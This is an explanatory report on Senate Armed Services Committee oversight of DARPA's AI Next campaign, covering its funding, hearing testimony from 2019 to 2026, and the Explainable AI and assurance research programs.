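# Senate Armed Services Committee oversight of DARPA's artificial intelligence research and the AI Next campaign

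## How the committee oversees DARPA, and what AI Next was

The Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC) oversees the US Department of Defense and drafts the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending levels. SASC's oversight includes the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research and has supported work on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s. SASC follows that work mainly through its Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. In September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a multiyear campaign to spend more than $2 billion on new and existing AI programs.

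The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The agency has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers spend its budget, then some $3.5 billion a year, through contracts with companies, universities and other laboratories. The managers generally stay three to five years and devise their own programs. They may choose projects without peer review, though DARPA's leaders must agree to start or end each one. Congress has supported this freedom and added to it by giving DARPA special hiring and contracting powers. The same freedom makes the work hard for outsiders to follow, because a program can change course between one budget request and the next.

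### The committee's means of oversight

SASC's most regular tool is authorizing funding, which influences DARPA's budget indirectly. An authorization approves a program and a funding level, but Congress provides the money through an appropriation in a separate law. Because the two can differ line by line, an authorized sum works more as a target than as a ceiling, as the budget analyst McGarry (2022) points out in *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*. SASC can signal that DARPA should spend more or less on something, but the appropriators make the final decision.

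Congress can also write a requirement or a prohibition into the NDAA itself, as it did for the coordination of military AI in section 238 of the act for fiscal year 2019. The committee can put instructions into the report that accompanies its bill. These instructions are not law, but agencies normally follow them. Senators can question officials at a hearing and then send them questions for the record, which the officials answer in writing and the committee prints with the transcript.

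Congress can restrict a single DARPA program, as it did with Total Information Awareness, but AI Next included no comparable program for it to single out. In 2003 DARPA was developing Total Information Awareness to search large databases for signs of terrorism. Some members of Congress and the American Civil Liberties Union attacked the system as an intrusion on Americans' privacy. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress restricted the program's funds by name in an appropriations law, not in the NDAA.

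### A campaign without a budget line

Congress authorizes research money by program element, a budget line that usually holds many projects under a general title. In *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), the justification for one such element, DARPA asked for $442.6 million for fiscal year 2020. Of this, $258.9 million was for cyber security, $22.5 million for computing hardware and related software, and $161.2 million, a little over a third, for "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis". The hardware project also involved AI, since it included a contest for radios that use machine learning to share the airwaves. A second element, covered in DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), came to $432.3 million. Of that, $220.8 million was for "math and computer sciences", a heading that doesn't show how much was for AI.

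The department put DARPA's total AI request for that year at $409 million. Even if that total included all of the AI project's funding, about $248 million of it was for other projects and program elements.

A senator who wanted to cut AI Next by a tenth would therefore have had no separate budget line to cut. A cut to the Information and Communications Technology element could also have reduced money for cyber security, and DARPA would have chosen which projects lost money unless the committee named one. Congress can direct added money more easily. DARPA lists a congressional addition of $25 million in fiscal year 2019 for foundational and applied AI, within the AI project. Congress also took $15.4 million from the element in general reductions that year, so the element's total rose by less than $10 million.

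After a subcommittee hearing on March 12, 2019, Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico wrote in a question for the record that the lack of a stand-alone AI program element made it harder to evaluate the Defense Department's AI funding, and he asked for a breakdown by element. His question appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021). Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who directed the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, agreed that the department needed a better view of its own spending, but his published answer included no breakdown. The acting secretary of defense had classified the department's total AI funding as secret, and Shanahan offered to provide it separately.

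Outside analysts had to estimate military spending on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* used a keyword search of 6,664 research budget activities. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, used several measures and found that the estimate changed with the definition.

### The three waves and the five areas

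Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, announced AI Next on September 7, 2018, at the close of a symposium for the agency's 60th anniversary. He justified the campaign using what DARPA calls the three waves of AI. In the first wave, from the 1960s, programmers wrote down experts' knowledge as rules; tax software is the usual example. In the second, which DARPA (2018) dates from the 1990s, machines learned statistical patterns from large sets of examples, as in face recognition. Third-wave systems were meant to reason in context, adapt to new situations and explain their conclusions. Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director and the leader of the campaign, summarized the three waves as "describe," "recognize" and "explain" in slides from October 2018 (Highnam, 2018).

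The argument for a third wave rested on the faults of the second. Machine-learning systems needed large amounts of good training data, coped badly with change, offered few guarantees of performance and could not explain their results to users. Walker held that their training had to cover every eventuality, which he thought costly and ultimately impossible. In 2019, Highnam showed the subcommittee two pictures of a panda that looked the same to a person, but a trained classifier labeled one a gibbon because someone had added faint digital noise to it. He also showed a stop sign that a machine read as a speed limit sign once it had a small sticker on it. The National Press Foundation's *An Inside Look at the Agency Funding the Pentagon’s Next-Generation Technology* includes a household example from John Everett, another DARPA official, in which a domestic robot cannot interpret the instruction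 to "pick up the living room".

DARPA sorted the work into five areas, which it describes most fully in *AI Next Campaign*. "New capabilities" meant applying AI to military problems and to the department's own paperwork. DARPA hoped, for example, that a security clearance could take a week and the accreditation of a software system a day. "Robust AI" was research into how AI systems fail. "Adversarial AI" dealt with deliberate attacks through doctored inputs, corrupted training data or the software itself. "High-performance AI" meant developing hardware that computes faster on less power, and methods that need far less labeled data. "Next-generation AI" covered common-sense reasoning and explanation, the second of which was already the subject of DARPA's Explainable AI program.

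AI Next was more conventional than its slogan suggested, because only the last of these areas was strictly third-wave research. The new capabilities area drew largely on AI that already existed, and the three in between were attempts to make machine learning safer or more efficient.

### How much of the $2 billion was new

DARPA always described the money as going to "new and existing programs", but did not say how it was split between them in the announcement, its written statement to the subcommittee or its campaign pages. The number of programs is also uncertain. At the launch, DARPA counted more than 20 programs that advanced AI and more than 60 that applied it, while its short summary page, *AI Next*, puts the number in the campaign at about 50.

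AI Next appears to have been largely a name for DARPA's whole AI budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* quotes Walker on a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would comprise all of the agency's AI investments. The trade publication Inside Defense also reported a five-year period. That works out to about $400 million a year, nearly what DARPA requested for all its AI research in fiscal year 2020.

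DARPA's AI budget did grow, however. Funding for the project with AI in its title rose from $69.2 million in fiscal year 2018 to a requested $161.2 million in fiscal year 2020. The clearest evidence of new money is that DARPA's 2020 request for Information and Communications Technology was $65.6 million more than it had previously planned, a difference it attributed to new AI programs. That is about 16 percent of the year's AI request. DARPA's total request rose by $129 million, to $3.6 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics, so any increase for AI beyond that amount would have had to come from other research.

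AI Next also doesn't account for all of the growth. In February 2018, seven months before Walker's speech, DARPA was already asking for more money to start AI programs (*Information & Communications Technology*, 2018). The amount AI Next added to what DARPA would have spent anyway is unknown.

### AI Exploration

The campaign included AI Exploration, a new form of program that DARPA had launched seven weeks before AI Next to test ideas for the third wave quickly. In DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), Highnam said the intent was to get researchers on contract quickly, and that successful projects could lead to larger programs.

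He told the subcommittee that the process begins when DARPA posts a topic. Anyone then has 30 days to respond, and respondents are typically universities and small businesses. DARPA makes its awards within the next 60 days, or 90 days from the posting, while an ordinary call for proposals takes six to nine months to produce a contract. Each award is worth up to $1 million and gives researchers about 18 months to test whether the idea is feasible. DARPA can move this quickly partly because it uses "other transactions", flexible agreements that Congress allows in place of standard government contracts.

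Joni Ernst, who chaired the subcommittee, asked in writing how the department's buying process delayed AI. Highnam replied, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's printed record, that DARPA had made 48 awards totaling $45 million, in less than 90 days on average. The awards averaged about $0.94 million, with a ceiling of $1 million, so at most six could have been for half a million or less. Together they made up a little over 2 percent of the campaign's funding.

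The committee could use these figures to judge the speed of AI Exploration but not its results. The scheme was eight months old at the time of the hearing, so no 18-month project could have finished. DARPA renewed it in August 2019 and continued it after AI Next ended. The University of Utah's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* alerted researchers to a further round, which SamSearch's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024) lists as open from December 5, 2024, to December 4, 2025.

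### The end of the campaign and AI Forward

DARPA's website now lists the AI Next campaign as complete but gives no end date. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* states that the agency invested more than $2 billion through AI Next starting in 2018. This is the sum DARPA announced at the start, and the agency does not break it down by year, program or area.

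AI Next's successor, AI Forward, was much smaller. DARPA had thought of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’* (2023), and held two workshops in the summer of 2023 for about 200 people from companies, universities and government. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, who directed the agency's Information Innovation Office, describes how the participants narrowed about 800 ideas to 35 and wrote short papers on them. DARPA expected to launch three AI Exploration topics as a result, but announced no overall funding figure for the initiative. The theme was trustworthiness: a theory of what AI systems can and cannot do, engineering methods that give predictable results, and better teamwork between people and machines.

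Fisher also said that roughly 70 percent of DARPA's programs now involved AI in some way. Highnam had put the share at about a third in 2019. This increase would have made it harder to give AI a separate budget line than when Heinrich remarked that there wasn't one.

### What became of the third wave

DARPA had forecast both what the next AI systems would be able to do and how researchers would build them. It predicted the abilities well. Large language models, which learn by predicting text from enormous collections, follow instructions in ordinary language, use context, take on tasks that nobody spelled out in their training, and give reasons for their answers. Given Everett's order about the living room, a chatbot can now work out what the speaker wants and list the steps.

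The forecast was wrong about method. These models are statistical learners, the kind of system whose limits were the reason for a third wave, and companies developed most of them, largely by making the models and their training data much bigger. In March 2023, Matt Turek, Fisher's deputy, told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT belonged to the second wave and that he had yet to see a successful example of the third. He credited the change to industry's investments and to DARPA's over several decades.

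DARPA's Machine Common Sense program, which began in October 2018, came close to the approach that succeeded. One group of researchers was building models that learn about objects, places and other agents as infants do. Another was to assemble a repository of common-sense knowledge by reading the web, using manual work, crowdsourcing and machine learning. Language models acquired much of the same knowledge from the web as a by-product of learning to predict words.

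Whether the third wave of AI has arrived depends on the definition. In 2018 DARPA described it mainly by what machines would be able to do, and large language models can do much of that. Turek also described it as a combination of rules and statistics, which excludes a purely statistical model, however capable. DARPA's announcement didn't include a date or a test, so senators had no agreed way to judge whether the third wave had arrived.

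Calling the wrong guess a waste would be unfair, because Walker had promised to work on problems too risky or too unprofitable for industry, and an agency with that job will sometimes back the losing method. Several of the faults that DARPA listed in 2018 also remain despite the change in scale. Turek compared current practice to building a bridge, driving trucks over it to see whether it falls down, and rebuilding it until it stays up. A language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so explanation in DARPA's sense is still an open problem. The work on robust and adversarial AI, which was based on the assumption that the military would be using machine learning for years, now looks like a better choice than the search for a replacement. DARPA did not tell the committee how the $2 billion was divided among the five areas, so senators could not see how much of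 it depended on the third wave.

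## DARPA's testimony to the committee, 2019 to 2026

Six months after announcing AI Next, DARPA sent its deputy director, Highnam, rather than its director, Walker, to answer the Emerging Threats subcommittee's questions about AI. The hearing, on March 12, 2019, covered the whole Defense Department's AI work, so Highnam testified with two other officials. They were Shanahan, who led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), created in June 2018 to put AI into use, and Michael Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The hearing lasted 76 minutes, and four of the subcommittee's nine members attended. Ernst and the senior Democrat, Gary Peters of Michigan, took turns leaving to vote.

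### Coordination and the handover to JAIC

Ernst began by asking how DARPA, JAIC and the armed services coordinated their AI research. Highnam replied that DARPA's program managers talk to the services before a program starts, to find out who would benefit if it worked. He was glad to have JAIC as a partner for the engineering, deployment and upkeep that software needs once the research is done.

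Shanahan was less sure that the department's AI projects all served a common purpose. By one count, it had 511 projects in fiscal year 2018 with AI as their main focus. He and DARPA were discussing when a DARPA project would be ready to move to JAIC, but he said "we don't have programs identified yet."

Shanahan's answer was fair, given that JAIC was nine months old and had 30 staff, and he had led it for only two months. JAIC also had reason to look elsewhere before turning to DARPA. Its first projects were predicting helicopter repairs and helping with disaster relief, and Shanahan wanted to use commercial products wherever he could, whereas DARPA's third-wave research might not be usable for years. Highnam added that DARPA seeks agreements with future users in the services and the intelligence agencies, so its research could also reach them without going through JAIC. No senator asked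 how many of DARPA's AI programs had such an agreement, and Highnam did not volunteer a number.

Heinrich asked about a rule requiring the services and other parts of the department to coordinate with JAIC on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. Shanahan said the rule was not fully in place. He had just given the example of a $200,000 university project that might prove important for autonomous vehicles, and had asked whether the department's leaders would know about it. Even fully in place, the rule would not have covered that project or a single AI Exploration award, which could not exceed $1 million.

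Heinrich also asked what benchmarks and deadlines the committee should use to judge JAIC. Shanahan suggested one year for delivering the first useful tools and two years for signs that the department was changing. No senator asked Highnam for comparable benchmarks for AI Next.

### China, small firms and the division of research money

Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire asked about the American strategy for staying ahead of China, which in 2017 set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Brown recommended federal research, the kind of scientific education that followed Sputnik, and a sense of national purpose. When she asked whether the country was doing this, he said it could always do more. Shanahan spoke about the shortage of AI specialists and about protecting data from theft.

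Highnam did not speak on the subject, but he had argued in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Highnam, 2019) that most research around the world concerned second-wave machine learning, while DARPA was both making the second wave more robust and pursuing a third. Nobody asked him to defend the claim that this gave the United States an edge. The claim looks weaker now that the competition centers on large language models, which are second-wave systems.

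Highnam told Shaheen that in fiscal year 2018, 36 percent of DARPA's AI research money went to larger companies, 14 percent to small companies, 34 percent to universities, and the remaining 16 percent to military laboratories, energy laboratories and others. She asked whether this was the right mix and how it compared with the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing. Highnam had never made the comparison and promised to take the question back with him, but the committee's printed record contains no answer.

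These percentages are limited evidence about AI Next. Highnam gave no dollar total, so the senators could not calculate how much any group received. The percentages also covered fiscal year 2018, which ended on September 30, 2018, about three weeks after Walker announced the campaign. They therefore showed how DARPA had distributed its AI money before AI Next, and the subcommittee would have needed the same figures for later years to see whether the campaign changed that distribution.

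Shaheen's underlying concern was small business. She suggested reserving more money for the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies fund research at small firms. Highnam pointed to AI Exploration, a recent change that tied DARPA's small-business awards to its main research programs, and a service that advises firms on selling what they discover. He did not say whether a larger reserve would help. Two years later he told her that small businesses received about 18 percent of DARPA's annual budget. That figure is not comparable to the earlier 14 percent, which covered only AI research.

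### A third of the programs

Highnam also told the senators that about a third of DARPA's programs either created AI or made heavy use of it. In his written statement, he counted more than 24 programs creating AI and more than 55 using it heavily, or about 80 altogether. These figures are consistent with the total of about 250 active programs that DARPA's director gave the subcommittee in 2022.

AI's share of the money was much lower. DARPA requested $409 million for AI in fiscal year 2020, out of a total of about $3.6 billion, or 11 percent. The share was probably lower because a program counted toward the third if it used machine learning at all, for example to allocate radio frequencies, even when most of its budget was for something else. The count therefore showed senators how widely DARPA used AI, but not how much it was spending on it. The count was also inexact, since Highnam said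 elsewhere in the same statement that more than 60 programs applied AI.

### The written questions

After the hearing, the senators sent 28 written questions, eight of them addressed wholly or partly to Highnam. Three of the eight, from Ernst, were about using AI for the department's business processes, one of the purposes of AI Next. Shanahan had agreed with her at the hearing that AI could help the department pass a financial audit. Highnam was more cautious in his written reply, saying that machine learning could help auditors find fraudulent transactions but that applying the accounting rules took common sense and knowledge of the organization that were "well beyond current AI capabilities."

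He advised the department to automate its repetitive tasks first. He also recommended installing software to record how employees handled unusual cases, because an AI system would have to learn from those records. DARPA had discussed the subject with the department's finance and information-systems agencies and planned another meeting. Ernst could conclude from this that this part of the campaign had barely begun. DARPA's announcement, which mentioned its hopes of one-week security clearances, had not made that clear.

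Highnam asked Congress for very little. When Ernst asked whether DARPA had met any roadblocks in buying new technology, Highnam reported none. Peters asked whether researchers needed a policy change to get data. Highnam sought none, explaining that DARPA reused data from earlier programs or created new data, and sometimes made unclassified imitations of secret data so that universities could take part. DARPA already had most of the freedoms that other parts of the department wanted, and because it needed nothing new from the committee, it had less reason to explain itself.

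### The $927 million

Heinrich asked the hearing's most searching questions about money, and he asked them in writing. The department had requested $927 million for AI in fiscal year 2020, and he wanted to know how it would be divided. Shanahan listed three parts:

| Recipient | Request for fiscal year 2020 |
|---|---|
| DARPA | $409 million |
| JAIC | $268 million |
| Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military video and images | $250 million |

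DARPA's share was the largest, at 44 percent. Shanahan described it as the money for AI Next, which supports the view that the campaign was a name for all of DARPA's AI research. At $409 million a year, $2 billion would last a little under five years, though DARPA did not give the committee that schedule.

The $927 million left out what the Army, Navy and Air Force spent on AI in their own programs. Heinrich's second question was about the department's total AI spending. He objected that AI had no program element of its own and pointed out that some of the money was inside the budgets of larger systems that included AI. The total was classified, so Shanahan's printed reply did not give it.

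He did describe how the department planned to improve its tracking of AI work. For fiscal year 2020, it was asking each component to report its AI funding. From 2021, the chief information officer would record AI spending in the information technology budget, and components would have to enter their AI projects in a central database. In March 2019 the department was still collecting the figures Heinrich wanted, so secrecy was only part of the difficulty.

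The committee could see from the breakdown that the department was asking for more money for DARPA's research than for either of the two efforts to put AI into use, and it could compare the three sums with the next year's. It could not tell what share of all military AI spending went to DARPA, or whether DARPA was duplicating work that the services paid for. A classified total would have helped senators work out DARPA's share in private, but they could not have quoted it in an open hearing or printed it in the report on their bill.

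The committee never saw DARPA's $409 million broken down by program or by the campaign's five areas. The classification does not explain this, because Shanahan gave the figure openly and DARPA described many of the programs in public. Heinrich had put both questions to Shanahan, who ran JAIC and had no control over DARPA's budget. None of the eight questions to Highnam concerned how much DARPA was spending on AI, or on what.

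### The statements of 2021 and 2022

DARPA officials described AI Next to the subcommittee again in April 2021 and April 2022. Highnam (2021), in *Defense Innovation and Research*, gave it about a page, after hypersonic missiles, vaccines and prosthetic hands. Stefanie Tompkins, by then DARPA's director, put it first among her examples a year later. Much of the wording was the same, and each repeated that the campaign was an investment of more than $2 billion. Neither account of the campaign included how much of that DARPA had spent. They updated the following counts, for which the 2019 figures come from Highnam's statement and written answers:

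| | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs advancing AI | more than 24 | more than 30 | more than 39 |
| Programs applying AI | more than 55 | more than 60 | more than 60 |
| AI Exploration awards to date | 48 | 141 | 244 |

DARPA was clearly starting more AI research, but a count of programs measures activity, not results. Tompkins (2022), in *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter*, gave one figure for results. Out of more than 37 AI Exploration topics, at least two, which she didn't name, had led DARPA to make significant further investments. That may be a respectable yield for research that DARPA chose for its high risk, and some of the projects were still running, but the subcommittee had no target to compare it with.

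In 2021 Highnam's list of the campaign's main areas began with automating the department's business processes, the subject of Ernst's written questions. Tompkins's later statement listed the other four areas in almost the same words but omitted that one without giving a reason.

The examples were more informative than the counts. Highnam chose Assured Autonomy, a program on the safety of machines that learn. Tompkins chose two, one of which was Learning with Less Labeling. Commercial AI systems learned from millions of hand-labeled examples, and they failed on military images, which are often noisy or degraded. DARPA wanted to cut the labeled data needed by a factor of a million. Researchers had so far cut it by a factor of a thousand, with a 10 percent loss of accuracy. Because the goal and the interim result were in the same units, the subcommittee could have asked about progress a year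 later.

Tompkins's other example was SIGMA+, a network of sensors to detect chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive attacks on cities. DARPA had tested the sensors in Indianapolis police vehicles for three months, using AI to distinguish simulated chemicals from the city's normal background, and had reduced nuisance alarms by 75 percent. SIGMA+ was a sensor program that used AI, so if it was representative of AI Next, as Tompkins wrote, the campaign included more than research on AI itself.

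### Whether senators followed up

By the hearing on April 21, 2021, the first AI Exploration projects should have finished their 18 months, and AI Next was about halfway through the five years Walker had mentioned. Eleven senators attended, under a new chair, Mark Kelly of Arizona. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Science and Technology, Technology Maturation, and Technology Transition* (2021), they asked about semiconductors, laboratories, small business and research in their own states, but none asked about AI Next by name.

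Peters came closest when he asked Highnam how worried he was that an enemy could take over military AI systems and make them give false results. Highnam agreed that adding AI gave attackers more targets. They could corrupt the data a system learned from, exploit their knowledge of the model, or break into the computers and sensors it ran on. He said DARPA had "a lot of work" under way against these threats. Peters replied that he would like to talk about it more at some point, then asked an Army general about drones. He did not ask which programs the work involved or whether any had succeeded.

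Ernst asked Highnam what the committee or the department should change to help the military adopt new technologies faster. He answered that this was DARPA's problem to solve and told the senators to "hold us to account." She then went on to the next witness.

Tim Kaine of Virginia worried that the committee made changes and then did not "go back a couple of years later" to ask whether they had worked. He was referring to a 2016 decision to split the Pentagon's acquisition office in two, which created the post of under secretary for research and engineering. None of the four witnesses could compare the new arrangement with the old. His concern also applied to AI Next, because the subcommittee heard about the campaign at its start and did not return to it when there might have been results.

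Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, testified with Tompkins on April 6, 2022. Tompkins mentioned AI only once in her spoken opening, as an aid to testing. Kelly, Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Tommy Tuberville of Alabama asked the first questions, which covered emerging technology in general, an earlier Pentagon strategy, hypersonic weapons and university research. None of these questions was about AI Next. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense's Posture for Support* (2022), Shyu said the department had more than 700 AI programs. Shanahan's figure for 2018 was 511, though the two may have counted differently.

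Rick Scott of Florida then asked each witness what would count as success. Tompkins said that DARPA makes many risky bets and judges them at different times. It looks for current and recent programs that have moved into real use, and it also looks back at investments from ten or twenty years earlier, some of which turn out to have changed everything. This is a sensible way to run such an agency, but it is awkward for a committee that writes a bill every year, because DARPA can say of almost any disappointing program that it is too early to tell. Whether current programs have moved into use is easier to check, and the subcommittee could have asked for a list of those that had.

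### The hearing of May 2026

On May 19, 2026, the subcommittee, again chaired by Ernst, reviewed the department's science and technology request for fiscal year 2027. DARPA had no witness of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, testified with officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force. In his opening remarks in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Michael mentioned DARPA once, in a list of six bodies that the department had "consolidated" under his leadership. He said the consolidation would reduce duplication.

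The arrangement was not new for DARPA. Shyu had told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2022 that her post oversaw the agency, and the director had still testified beside her. The more important name on Michael's list was the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had absorbed JAIC. In 2019 JAIC had belonged to the department's chief information officer, so DARPA had to hand over research to a separate part of the Pentagon. By 2026 one official was responsible for both DARPA and the office receiving its research. That should make the handover easier to arrange, and it gives senators one person to ask about it. But when DARPA sends no witness, senators hear about its research from someone with many other things to report.

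Ernst said she wanted to understand how the military was using the best models from America's leading AI companies and how it was using autonomous systems. The senior Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, said that private companies, not government-funded laboratories, were leading this new kind of warfare. In 2019 the subcommittee had asked how government-funded research would reach the military, but now it was mostly asking how the military would get technology that companies had already built.

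Michael's priorities were similar. He had cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six, one of which was "applied artificial intelligence". He reported that 1.4 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, and that the leading AI companies had agreed to put their models on its classified networks. This may explain why DARPA had become a smaller part of the discussion, though it does not show that the agency was doing less AI research.

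Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said he did not think the witnesses had put their budget requests on the record. The Army's witness had already given his, about $2.8 billion for science and technology, some 11 percent more than the year before. Reed asked all four for their figures, a comparison with the previous year, and the main increases and cuts. Michael said it had been a confusing year for budgets. His office had asked for about $1 billion more for its core research and development, and separately for two large sums, one for computing power and one for a group to coordinate autonomous weapons. His answer did not include a separate figure for DARPA.

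## The explainable AI and assurance programs

At the 2019 hearing, the Emerging Threats subcommittee also asked whether the military could trust the AI it was paying for. The witnesses pointed to two DARPA programs. Explainable AI (XAI) aimed to show users why a system had reached a decision, and Assured Autonomy aimed to keep machines that learn within safe limits. DARPA soon added Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to defend AI systems against attacks.

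### The answers of 2019

The classifier in Highnam's panda example gave its wrong answer with high certainty, so its confidence would not have warned users of the error. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's printed record, Highnam called such methods "very literal" and said they had no grasp of meaning. He added that tricks like the sticker on the stop sign took camouflage "to a whole new level."

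Peters asked the witnesses about their main ethical concerns. After Shanahan described how the department tested its algorithms, Peters called relying on engineers for ethics a "somewhat narrow approach" and asked whether Shanahan and Highnam also worked with philosophers and ethicists. Highnam said there was "always more to do" and described an ethics panel that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, had led at a DARPA conference the week before. One panel is weak evidence that ethicists influenced DARPA's research, and Highnam did not say whether any ethicists advised its programs.

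Turning to technical problems, he said that people who choose training data can unintentionally build their own biases into a system, and that the military might put AI into use before anyone understands how it fails. Machine learning can help a ground vehicle or an aircraft adapt to unexpected conditions, he explained, but without some assurance that it will stay within safe limits, "you have to think hard" before putting it on the street or in the air. He was describing the Assured Autonomy program, which appears in the transcript as "short autonomy", apparently a mishearing.

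Heinrich asked in writing how the department was addressing the ethics and safety of military AI. Highnam named Assured Autonomy and provided a link to a recording of the ethics panel. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who had not attended the hearing, asked Shanahan whether the department treated ethical issues separately from errors and unwanted outcomes. Shanahan cited XAI and the ethical principles that the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, was drafting.

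The two programs were at best a partial answer to a question about ethics. A good explanation might help an operator notice that a drone has misidentified a truck, and a safety guarantee might keep the drone out of forbidden airspace. But neither can settle whether to let the drone attack or who is responsible if it does.

Highnam's written statement set out XAI's aims but gave no results, although some existed by then. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that the research teams held their first formal evaluations in the fall of 2018 and discussed the results at a program meeting that winter. Highnam's case for XAI also included a year-old sentence about sensors producing more data than people can absorb, almost identical to one in DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018).

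### Explanation without loss of accuracy

XAI began in May 2017, 16 months before DARPA announced AI Next, and ended in 2021. DARPA wanted systems that could explain their reasons to a user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and indicate how they would behave in the future.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, show why this is hard with a simple model that predicts an apartment's rent:

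rent = 500 + 2.1 × area + 0.6 × number of bedrooms

In a simple model of house prices, anyone can see how much each extra bedroom adds to the price. A deep neural network may compute thousands or millions of intermediate values between the input and the answer, and most of them do not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods, such as deep networks, were the hardest to explain, and that the easiest to explain, such as decision trees, were the least accurate. Gunning and Aha call their graph of this trade-off "notional", so it illustrated an expectation, not a measurement. The program's goal was to improve explanations while keeping accuracy high, and DARPA funded 11 teams to try three strategies:

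- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that its internal parts correspond to recognizable features. A team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual artificial neurons to concepts, so that a system could report that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.
- **Interpretable models** have a structure that people can follow from the start, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes.
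- **Model induction** treats the system as a sealed box. Researchers vary the inputs, watch how the outputs change, and build a simpler model that behaves in about the same way.

The explanations also varied. Some teams' systems highlighted the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, and others produced written sentences. Rutgers University's system showed users the training examples that best accounted for an answer. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision, for example that a vehicle turned west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight.

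DARPA tested the methods on two kinds of military problem. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from a system that has searched large amounts of video, images and text, and must decide which to report and which are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator reviews what an autonomous system did on a simulated mission and decides which tasks to give it next time. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy, and the other three on both.

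### Measuring an explanation

The program's evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, planned experiments in which people did a task under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. Comparing full explanations with none would show whether explanations helped. Comparing the new system with the standard one would show whether the researchers had sacrificed accuracy to get them. A group led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which studied the psychology of explanation, helped to choose the measures. The main ones that involved users were:

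| Measure | What researchers looked for |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether users rated the explanation as clear, complete and useful |
| Understanding | Whether users could predict what the system would do in new situations |
| Task performance | Whether users did the job better |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users knew when to rely on the system and when not to |

The last of these is stricter than it may seem, because the aim was for users to trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. A user who trusts the system more after reading its explanations has not necessarily benefited.

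### An agent with nothing to explain

Druce and colleagues, from Charles River Analytics, Brown University and the University of Massachusetts, began with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. They trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, which rewards moves that lead to higher scores. The network played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but the team's software could not sensibly explain the network's moves.

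The researchers eventually suspected the player instead of the explanation software. They removed enemies from the game, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player to another spot. Each time the score collapsed, even when the change didn't make the game harder. The network had memorized good moves for familiar situations but had no general strategy. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says to, with no idea what the character would do otherwise.

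More varied training helped. In another game, CoinRun, networks trained on 10,000 versions coped with 80 or 90 percent of new ones, depending on the training method. The Amidar result matters for DARPA's promise to the committee because Highnam had presented explanation as the way to build trust. Some systems have no reasoning to report, and an accurate explanation of them should lead people to trust them less.

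### When explanations helped

The team's main user study was more encouraging. Players of the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base with two squads of five marines and could hand one squad to an AI helper. The researchers used hidden rules to make the helper fail in about a third of the attacks. One rule made it stop fighting if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

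Players understood the helper better and scored higher after studying explanations of its past moves. They learned when to use it, and some lured enemies out of the bottom left so that it would keep working. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations.

This is good evidence that explanations can help, but the conditions were favorable. The players already had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game. An experimenter taught them to use the explanation screen and had them read explanations aloud, and they studied the helper's moves after the game, not during it. The researchers had also planted the failures, so there was a definite cause to find, which was not true of the Amidar player. An earlier version of the study used a more complicated game and had only limited success, because an hour was too short to explain the AI's behavior to a non-expert.

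Some players understood correct explanations but rejected them, arguing that they "made no sense" because a person would never fail in that way. Others described the helper as scared or overwhelmed when it was following a simple rule. Soldiers with experience of ordinary software or human teammates could easily make the same mistakes.

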